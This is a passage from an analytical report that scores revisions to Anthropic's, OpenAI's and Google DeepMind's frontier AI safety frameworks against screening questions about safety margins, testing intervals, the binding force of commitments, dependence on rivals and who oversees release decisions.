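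In version 2.0, Google DeepMind kept the logic but removed the numbers from the main text. An "alert threshold" should still indicate that a model may reach a critical level before the next tests, and the company may test more often or move the alert if its buffer looks too small. Since Google DeepMind can now choose both the interval and the buffer, the answer is yes for both Margin and Detection. The Margin flag is weaker, because a smaller buffer would be reasonable if the company tested more often.

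There are good reasons to stop using compute as the trigger. OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so a model might become dangerous well before its compute doubled. Outsiders can also see a release, but they usually can't tell when effective compute has risen 4-fold.

The drawback is that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it or it sabotages research inside the company. The successors only partly cover unreleased models. OpenAI's version 2 includes AI agents that only its staff use, provided they substantially advance the frontier. Anthropic's version 3.4 requires the company to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic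 makes that determination, and a fixed testing interval would help it do so in time.

### A lower threshold at Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the Critical Capability Levels and cover risks of significant but not severe harm. The one for weapons applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of such harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Before releasing such a model outside the company, Google DeepMind must judge whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is acceptable. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, it also needs a safety case.

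The company previously had no formal duty to act until a model triggered the alert for the critical level. It now has a duty at a lower level of ability, and the critical level hasn't changed. The company must therefore act further ahead of severe danger, and it has one more level to test for. The answers to the Margin and Detection questions are both no, which is correct because the revision tightens the framework. A cruder question, such as whether a threshold had changed, would have flagged the revision.

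The other Tracked Capability Level is less of an advance. It covers models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Version 2.0 had a Critical Capability Level with almost the same definition, so this level doesn't trigger action any earlier than that one did.

Google DeepMind also says in the version 3.1 glossary that it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels. That sounds like a much smaller gap than the 6-fold buffer in version 1.0. The wording may just be loose, since the main text still says that the alert should come early enough to cover the wait until the next assessment. Neither passage gives a figure, so the answer on Margin is unclear.

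### The scores

Three of the twelve changes have a reference judgement, and the right question flagged all three. For two of them, the evidence comes from Anthropic's own account of its lapses, so a less candid developer would have left less evidence to score. As with Triggers, these cases don't show how often the questions raise false alarms.

| Change | Margin | Detection | Reference judgement | Result |
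|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0: 6-fold buffer removed | Yes | No | Anthropic said that it had not fully established the buffer and couldn't predict buffers confidently | Hit for Margin |
| Anthropic 2.0: interval goes from three months to six | No | Yes | Anthropic said that it had extended the interval | Hit for Detection |
| Anthropic 2.0: argued case replaces fixed tests | No | Unclear | A commenter objected, then conceded the point | Not counted |
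| Anthropic 2.0: 1% rule dropped | No | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.0: inconclusive evidence no longer favours action | Yes | No | None known | Not counted |
| Anthropic 3.0: schedule for reports replaces the 4-fold rule | No | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| OpenAI 2: no general duty to test fine-tuned models | No | Yes | Adler criticized the change and its omission from the list | Hit for Detection |
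| OpenAI 2: greater use of automated tests | No | Unclear | None known | Not counted |
| OpenAI 2: tests no longer due after a 2-fold rise | No | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| Google DeepMind 2.0: "regularly" replaces set intervals and a set buffer | Yes | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| Google DeepMind 3.1: Tracked Capability Level for weapons | No | No | None known | Not counted |
| Google DeepMind 3.1: alerts come "marginally earlier" than critical levels | Unclear | No | None known | Not counted |

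## Question 5: does a duty become an aim or depend on rivals?

The Force question is about how firmly a developer has committed to a measure, regardless of how strong the measure is. A duty to keep logs for 30 days has more force than an aim to make a model impossible to steal, though achieving that aim would protect people far better.

The table sets out a rough scale. Every if-then promise depends on what a model can do, so "conditional" here describes only duties that depend on what other developers do.

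| Level of force | What the developer must do | Example from Anthropic's version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty | Carry out the measure whatever rivals do | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" |
| Conditional duty | Carry it out only if rivals are in a certain position | If it has a clear lead, "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| Public goal | Try, and report the result | The Roadmap's "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" |
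| Recommendation | Nothing | "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its models are safe |

The verb in a sentence doesn't reliably show its level. For models that meet the automated-research threshold, Anthropic says "We will" and lists several projects, including ambitious security research and using AI to check logs of its own development work. But according to a footnote, the list only summarizes other parts of the policy and related documents, and several of the projects are non-binding Roadmap goals. A scorer therefore has to find the passage that determines how binding each "will" is.

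### What Anthropic promised before version 3.0

In version 2.2, Anthropic kept its general promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and said what it would do if the safeguards weren't ready. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't provide immediately, the company could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those didn't work, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps.

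Under an exception in a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

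The exception had broadened over time. Williams and Freund trace it back to version 1.0 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article on GovAI's research blog. That version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0 on, a rival only had to be careless enough to pose a serious risk. The answer on Force is yes for that change, and Anthropic's change log doesn't mention it.

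### Version 3.0 reverses the default

Under version 3.0, Anthropic plans to maintain its existing ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what its rivals do, but many of the stronger safeguards for future models are only recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that dramatically accelerated AI research, version 2.2 required at least security against theft by states, while version 3.0 only recommends security of roughly that strength.

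Another duty became an expectation. Once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Version 2.2 required a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects to be able to make such an argument but doesn't guarantee it.

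The general promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards is gone. In its place, Appendix A has three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay its work as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
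- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk. It will delay until it can.
- If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It won't necessarily delay.

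The first two commitments cover only models past the automated-research threshold.

Version 2.2 already had its exception for reckless rivals, so both versions are conditional and are at the same level of the scale, which makes the change look smaller than it was. Suppose Anthropic has a model that meets the automated-research threshold but doesn't yet have adequate safeguards for it.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
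|---|---|---|
| None is close | Must hold back | Must delay |
| All those close to it have strong safeguards | Must hold back | Must delay until it matches them |
| One is close and reckless | May lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
| It can't tell how close or careful they are | Must hold back | No duty to delay |

The most important difference is in the last row, where Anthropic used to need a reason to release itself from the promise and now needs evidence about its rivals before the promise binds it. Williams and Freund similarly say that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if others did less, whereas now it starts lower and does more if others do or if it has a clear lead. The last row may also be the most common situation, since Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. The second commitment requires strong evidence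 about all competitors, so even one secretive competitor could keep it from applying.

If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its models add little to a high overall risk, it must explain in its Risk Report how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic calls its main reason a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If one paused while the others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

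Anthropic also found that its thresholds had not worked as hoped. In its announcement of version 3.0, it said it had expected that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But by February 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The same tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company that paused on evidence like this might not persuade any others to pause.

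Anthropic also argued that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited RAND's judgement that level 5, the top of its security scale, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But Anthropic's own recommendation for the automated-research threshold is roughly level 4, and version 2.2 said only that something stronger than protection against states might be needed. Level 4 may also be too hard for a company that wants to keep up with its rivals, but the difficulty of level 5 doesn't establish that.

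The last argument is that a promise to pause misleads people if Anthropic would not really pause, and that it can also distort the tests. According to Williams and Freund, one justification for the change was that crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Later events partly fit this argument. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated-research threshold, an announcement that could have been far more expensive under the old policy. However, a company that is selling shares has other reasons to disclose such things.

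### The critics and GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0. They worried most about the loss of the promise to pause, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, Anthropic would have faced scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators if it had broken the promise. Keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and a real pause might have prompted others to act. They thought a Risk Report that admits a high risk and then justifies deployment anyway would have much less effect.

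They also objected that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might weaken their own promises without adding anything like Risk Reports. Anthropic had not corrected people who took the old promise as binding, and those people might trust the new promises less. If the core problem was collective action, by its own logic Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. It could also have made more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its Roadmap goals or board approval before it deployed models above a certain level.

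On balance, though, their view became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and the exception had always made the promise conditional. They thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports partly made up for the loss, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Of the three options they saw, they preferred dropping the promise and explaining why over keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the exception when the time came.

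Anthropic could also have moved the exception from a footnote into the main text and kept the old default. That would have been just as honest that it might not pause, and Anthropic would still have been bound when it couldn't tell what its rivals were doing. The honesty argument therefore supports stating the exception prominently but gives little reason to reverse the default. To justify the reversal, Anthropic needs to show that pausing alone usually does harm even when the evidence about rivals is unclear. That is plausible for a pause of several years but much less so for one of several weeks.

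### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause in version 2 of its framework, allowing it to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

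The reasoning rests on marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what already exists. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may only send them to the rival. This argument holds only if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to get, which is presumably why OpenAI has to assess the overall effect as well as the rival's behaviour.

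The table compares this with Anthropic's old exception and with the rules in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

| | Anthropic 2.2 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals must do first | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and pose a serious risk to the world | Build or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Offer similarly capable models with few safeguards, or secure such models no better |
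| Proof needed | None stated | Rigorous confirmation | None stated |
| Disclosure | Must acknowledge the overall level of risk | Must announce the adjustment | None stated |
| Lowest level allowed | None stated | Above the rival's | For security, the level of similar models; for deployment, none stated |

OpenAI's clause is the most careful of the three. Because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, two companies with the same clause could not use it against each other, since each would have to be more protective than the other. Anthropic's old exception would have let two companies each lower their safeguards and cite the other as the reason. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards a long way. If they stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 60%, the requirement alone would allow OpenAI to fall to 61%, and only its own judgement about overall risk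 would prevent that.

A less conspicuous passage also lets OpenAI take rivals into account. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for a launch, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards on other companies' models. Unlike the more demanding clause, this passage doesn't require a public announcement or safeguards stronger than the rival's. If weak safeguards elsewhere can make OpenAI's own look sufficient, the company may never need to use that clause. A fuller review should have examined how the two fit together.

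The clause lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards" when a rival reaches Critical. It isn't clear whether that includes lifting the halt on developing Critical models, which is OpenAI's firmest promise.

The answer on Force is yes for both passages. In the first framework, the risk ceiling did not depend on other companies' models. In the change log, OpenAI says it will "clarify" its focus on marginal risk, but this understates the change, which newly allows OpenAI to require less.

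### Google DeepMind's comparisons with other models

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework treats rivals' behaviour as one of the ordinary considerations in deciding whether a risk is acceptable, not as an exception. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. By the same reasoning, it can accept less than the recommended security when rivals do no better.

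The framework's introduction gives a broader reason, which is that some measures would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This is true of protecting weights, for example, because a thief needs only one poorly guarded model. It is less true of measures against a company's own model sabotaging its research, because those can help even if no other company adopts them.

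Google DeepMind has the most freedom of the three, since it can take account of weak rivals without invoking a special rule or telling anyone. Version 3.1 of its framework keeps the option of accepting lower security, so there is no change to flag under Question 5.

### Did the policy require Anthropic's pause in November 2026?

A duty might not determine how a developer behaves. Anthropic gave an unusually direct test of this on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes three separate steps, which some other news reports combined. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that screen for misuse. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it did more testing,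 and delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The policy almost certainly didn't require any of this. The nearest rule is the duty to keep Anthropic's classifiers at least as robust as the first generation. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", but they could fall short of that standard and still be much better than the first generation. Anthropic's industry recommendation on weapons calls for safeguards that are hard to get around, but it doesn't bind the company.

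Appendix A is the other candidate. Anthropic said it had met the automated-research threshold, so part of the first commitment may have applied. That commitment also required clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, and Anthropic has not publicly claimed to have any. Nor has it claimed that all its competitors have strong safeguards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". Version 3.1 had already said that Anthropic might pause when the policy didn't require it.

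Version 2.2 might well have made the release pause compulsory. If a model's classifiers were below the standard it needed, they would probably have failed the version's red-teaming test unless other measures filled the gap, and Anthropic would then have had to restrict deployment. The delay to pretraining is harder to judge. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, so training could continue at that level. If its research had accelerated enough to also meet the old threshold, Anthropic would have needed security against state attackers, and the delay could have lasted far longer than six weeks.

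### Does force predict conduct?

The November pause suggests that a developer can hold back without a duty to do so. Other evidence from Anthropic supports this. In February 2026 it set a Roadmap goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic reports that it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bug bounties. By April it had also met two other Roadmap goals, to launch its ambitious security projects and to write an internal report on how keeping more or different data could improve its safeguards.

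Anthropic had a firm duty to finish a round of tests on time, but it finished late. It also replaced its firmest promise before any model required it to either pause or break that promise.

A firm duty still seems to have worked when the target was hard but within reach. Anthropic credits its old policy with making it develop better classifiers, because it had to meet the ASL-3 standard. A good record on its Roadmap goals is less impressive than one on goals set by an outsider would be, because Anthropic chose the goals partly because it thought they were achievable, and it grades them itself.

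Outside pressure may also explain the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. The company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors didn't punish it for the delay.

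The pause is somewhat awkward for Anthropic's argument in February that it couldn't commit to holding back alone, since it held back alone nine months later. By then, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause all AI development, and he presents Anthropic's restraint as a way to press other companies to follow. A short delay by a leading company is compatible with that view, particularly as Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and should make up some of the lost time. But the pause suggests that Anthropic could have promised in version 3.0 to delay briefly, for instance by up to six weeks when its classifiers weren't ready, even if it couldn't promise an unlimited delay.

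One of Amodei's proposals has the same structure as version 3.0, in which the company does a modest version alone and recommends a stronger one for everyone. He suggests that the law should make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, called the essay a step in the right direction but favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. So even this much stricter plan ultimately depends on a rival. He disagrees with Anthropic mainly about the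 default, since he would pause first and then find out what the rival does.

A voluntary pause also differs from a required one in how it ends. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. An employee or auditor can only ask whether Anthropic is satisfied, because the policy set no condition for resuming that they could check.

### The scores

Even without this question, the other five would have flagged version 3.0 several times. Triggers flags the missing threshold for replacing entry-level researchers, Margin flags the weaker burden of proof, and Detection flags that testing no longer follows every 4-fold rise in effective compute. Safeguards flags the loss of the requirement for security against states, and Oversight flags the new arrangements for external review.

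None of them clearly flags the removal of the general promise. "Acceptable" risk isn't a specific control or pass mark, so the Safeguards question doesn't clearly cover the promise, which could have disappeared while every threshold, margin and test stayed the same. Yet Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from implied commitments to pause its biggest change. Without the Force question, version 3.0 would still have gone to fuller review, but the reviewers would have had no flag on this change.

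Four of the eight changes below have a reference judgement, and the question's answers match all four. Two of those answers are a correct "no", which the Triggers, Margin and Detection questions couldn't provide. But the evidence for all four comes largely from one article about one revision.

| Change | Answer | Reference judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0: exception widens from emergencies to careless rivals | Yes | None known | Not counted |
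| Anthropic 3.0: commitments that depend on rivals replace the general promise | Yes | Williams and Freund criticized the loss; Karnofsky acknowledged the move | Hit |
| Anthropic 3.0: security against states becomes a recommendation | Yes | Williams and Freund said that it weakened future security commitments | Hit |
| Anthropic 3.0: written case on misaligned models becomes an expectation | Yes | None known | Not counted |
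| Anthropic 3.0: Roadmap adds public goals | No | Williams and Freund welcomed it | Correct no |
| Anthropic 3.0: new commitment to try to match a rival's better safeguard | No | Williams and Freund called it valuable | Correct no |
| OpenAI 2: safeguards adjustable if a rival lacks comparable ones | Yes | None known | Not counted |
| OpenAI 2: rivals' deployments count when judging safeguards | Yes | None known | Not counted |

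## Question 6: does it alter who decides, who checks or who sees the evidence?

A framework can keep all its thresholds, tests and safeguards and still protect people less if a revision changes who applies them. For example, whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk depends on who makes that judgement. The Oversight question covers who can decide that a model may proceed, who can question or overturn that decision, and who can see the evidence behind it.

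The powers to decide, to check and to see the evidence can belong to different people, but they depend on each other. A board's power to reverse a release is of little use if the board learns of the release a month later or never sees the test results.

Unlike the other five questions, this one flags improvements as well as losses. It could be given a direction instead:

*Does the change reduce anyone's power to stop, check or see?*

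The reworded question uses "stop" instead of "decide" because anyone whose approval a model needs can stop it by withholding approval. It uses "anyone" because, under the scoring rules, one person's gain can't offset another's loss. Each case below includes answers to both wordings.

### Anthropic's Board stops approving tests

In version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023), the tests for autonomous replication were part of the policy, so Anthropic could change them only by amending it. An amendment required the Board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees who elect part of the Board. If a model triggered a warning during training and Anthropic concluded that the test was too cautious, the company had to write new tests and amend the policy to include them before training could continue.

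Version 2.0 ended this because, Anthropic explained, its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval by the Board to be practical. That is fair, since directors are not well placed to judge a biology test, and slow approval could keep a worse test in use. But the Board's approval mattered most when a model had just triggered a warning and the people who wanted to continue were arguing that the test was wrong. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could settle that argument themselves. The answer is yes on both wordings, and the flag is a hit because Anthropic acknowledged the change.

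The Officer also gained duties. In version 1.0, the job was to make sure that Anthropic carried out the policy. In version 2.0, the Officer also approves training and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, receives reports of violations and decides what unclear passages mean. Someone who approves a decision and receives the complaints about it is a weak independent check. Anthropic partly addressed this by promising that complaints about the Officer could go to the Board. In the current version, staff can also go to an executive who doesn't report to the Officer.

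Version 1.0 didn't say who interpreted it, so it is unclear whether the wider duties reduced anyone else's power. Who interprets the policy matters in cases like Anthropic's replacement of its placeholder autonomy tests, because under version 2.0 the Officer could have ruled that no amendment was necessary.

Around the same time, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, would take over as Officer from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. This change would not show up under either wording, because the framework describes the post and not who holds it.

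The Trust lost its quarterly report on how well the company was carrying out the policy, which Anthropic doesn't mention in the change log. Under version 1.0, the Officer had to send that report to both the Board and the Trust. Under version 2.0, Anthropic promises only the Board updates on violations, although the Trust does receive the reports behind each decision to proceed. The answer to Question 6 is yes on both wordings.

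### Risk Reports and external review

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in version 3.0. Under the current procedure, its own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the Board and the Trust.

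Under version 2.0, the two executives had to share a decision to proceed with both bodies "before moving forward". Neither body had a formal veto, but a director who hears of a decision in advance can still object in time. The change in order probably dates from version 3.0. The question's original wording does not cover this change, because the same people still decide, check and see the evidence. If the question includes a direction, the answer is yes, because directors have less chance to stop a release.

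The Board and the Trust each gained a veto over going ahead when marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's case for doing so, because both must then approve the Risk Report. The Trust can't block a change to the policy itself, however. The policy also doesn't specify who judges whether the role is "major". If the chief executive and the Officer make that judgment, they have some control over whether they need approval.

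Version 3.0 also introduced external review, in which an outside organization reads a private version of the report and publishes its comments. Anthropic must arrange a review if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is "significantly redacted", which means readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The redaction condition is hard to avoid, because the chief executive, the Officer, the Board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. The model condition is easier to avoid, because Anthropic itself decides whether a model has passed the threshold.

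Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone there. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They can publish criticism, including of the redactions, as long as they leave out confidential details.

External reviewers can't stop a release. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the executives have already decided. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing external review before the Board and the Trust do theirs.

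The original wording flags both Risk Reports and external review, while the directed wording flags neither. Williams and Freund thought Risk Reports partly made up for the lost promise to pause, so flagging them is a false alarm.

In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2. The current policy has no such promise, which probably disappeared in version 3.0, and the government body now has less assurance of seeing anything. Anthropic may have similar legal duties in its separate compliance documents, but the answer for the framework is yes on both wordings.

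### The Trust's new powers

A commentator argued in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a forum post about the first version, that the Trust would not be a meaningful check in practice. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Trust somewhat more power and information. The Trust can request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly on training, test results, safeguards and risks.

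The power to request a review is probably the most useful of these, because the Trust could use it when no model has crossed a threshold and the mandatory rule doesn't apply. The Trust still can't stop a release outside the marginal-risk case, and a review it requests may be private, so the public might learn nothing from it.

The original wording flags all three changes and the directed wording flags none. Anthropic's executives can no longer choose the reviewers alone, but the directed wording doesn't flag this because choosing reviewers isn't a power to stop, to check or to see the evidence.

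### Version 3.4 narrows one power and widens another

Anthropic's rules on what its staff can read have changed more than once.

| Version | All staff with regular clearance | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Summaries | Minimally redacted reports |
| 3.3 | Unredacted Risk Reports | No separate rule |
| 3.4 | Minimally redacted Risk Reports | Unredacted Risk Reports, for at least 200 employees |

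Anthropic said that some information might be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share with every employee who has regular clearance, especially as the company grows. A smaller audience could even improve the reports, because writers could include the most sensitive evidence, which they would otherwise have a reason to leave out. The Board, the Trust and external reviewers would then see that evidence too.

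The drawback is a weaker check on redactions. Anthropic itself points out that the many employees with the unredacted report can object if the public version hides too much, which could lead to an external review. Someone with the minimally redacted version can still compare it with the public one, but can't judge a passage that is missing from both. The policy doesn't specify who picks the 200 or whether they must come from different teams. The minimum also stays at 200 as the company grows, so it would fall from one employee in ten at a company of 2,000 to one in fifty at 10,000.

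In the same version, Anthropic promised to disclose each redaction in the public report and said it would aim to give a brief reason. It says its previous report already met this standard, so readers mainly gain a firm promise rather than new information.

The two changes are hard to score together with the directed wording, because employees see less and the public sees slightly more. The scoring rules treat them separately because Anthropic could have made either without the other, so the answer is yes for staff access and no for redactions. The right comparison for staff access is with version 3.3, even if ordinary staff still see more than they did under version 2.0. Anthropic acknowledges that the full report no longer has to go to all regular-clearance staff, so the flag is a hit on both wordings.

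Version 3.4 also says that Anthropic can split a report between external reviewers, as long as each section is seen by at least one of them. This makes sense, because an expert on biological weapons may know little about automated research. But a risk described in one section can make a risk in another more serious, and a reviewer who sees only one section may not be able to tell. For example, mediocre security matters more if the model would greatly speed up a thief's own AI research. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. If the old text already allowed splitting, reviewers lost no access, so the directed answer is unclear.

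The last of these changes allows a Risk Report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic expects this to make thorough reports easier to write, because staff won't have to add recent developments at short notice. But reports can be six months apart, so if Anthropic changed a safeguard the day after one report's coverage date, the change might not appear in a report for about seven months. Separate rules require Anthropic to publish sooner about much riskier new models, so the delay mostly affects news about safeguards and working practices.

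The answer is no under the original wording, because the same people still read the report, but yes under the directed wording, because what they read can be older. Anthropic acknowledges that it no longer has to include very recent changes in the report, so the directed wording correctly flags the revision and the original wording misses it.

### OpenAI keeps its decision-makers but drops some checks

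Almost the same people advise and decide in both versions of OpenAI's framework. Most of the changes are to the information that reaches everyone else.

| | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Can reverse the decision | Board | Board |
| Regular reports to the Board | Monthly | None required, but a Board committee can demand reports |
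| Outside checks on capability tests | Independent audits | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
| Staff access | Reports and decisions, with redactions | Summaries on request |
| Public access | No clear duty | Results and reasoning for major deployments |

The beta version of OpenAI's framework required the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the Board. The Board was also supposed to get the documents it needed without asking. *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) gives the Board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports. The power to require reports is substantial on paper, but to use it, directors have to know that there is something to ask about.

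The beta also required qualified outsiders to audit the tests, by either reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. The Safety Advisory Group could set the frequency of these audits, with no minimum, but OpenAI could not comply by deciding that an audit was unnecessary, as it now can with outside testing. In the change log, OpenAI says it will "clarify the governance process" and describes the advisory group's role, but doesn't mention the audits or the monthly reports.

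Under both wordings of the question, the answer is yes for the audits, the monthly reports and staff access. For the new duty to publish results, the answer is yes only under the original wording. OpenAI can redact the results, but the duty still gives outsiders more than the beta clearly promised.

### Google DeepMind names its councils, then stops

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) didn't say who would make decisions. It left alerting outside bodies and involving third parties for future work.

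Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) required a response plan for a model that reached an alert threshold. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the plan, such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. Google DeepMind (2025) described this council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, as a body that makes recommendations, so it is unclear how often it would have made the final decision.

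Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) names no council and doesn't require anyone to approve response plans. An "appropriate governance function" must still find the safety case adequate before release. But a response plan comes earlier, when a model may only be approaching a critical level, so dropping the approval requirement removed an early opportunity to stop or redirect the work. For this change, the answer is yes on both wordings of the question. Google also moved the review of its compliance with the framework to unnamed bodies. These could be the same people as before, so the answer to the directed wording is unclear for that change.

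Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds a one-paragraph section on governance. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate problems, and says that responsibilities are clearly allocated, but not to whom. The section doesn't give anyone a power or take one away, so the answer is no on both wordings. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists the section among the revision's changes and judges the revision an improvement overall, but mainly because of other changes, so its verdict isn't evidence for or against flagging the governance section.

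Google names some governance bodies outside the framework. According to its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. The forum may well be the framework's "appropriate governance function", but the framework doesn't commit Google to using it.

Google DeepMind's disclosure rules have hardly changed since version 2.0, which added an aim to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Google decides whether a risk meets that description and whether sharing information would help. The addition triggers Question 6 under the original wording but not under the directed wording.

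### The scores

The original wording flags 21 of the 24 changes below, and the directed wording flags 10. Ten of the original flags disappear, all on changes that gave someone more power or information. Only the one on Risk Reports counts as a false alarm, because the other nine changes have no reference judgement, but a reviewer would have had to deal with all ten. Three more of the original flags become unclear answers. In live use, unclear answers also go to fuller review, so the directed wording would have sent 13 changes there instead of 21.

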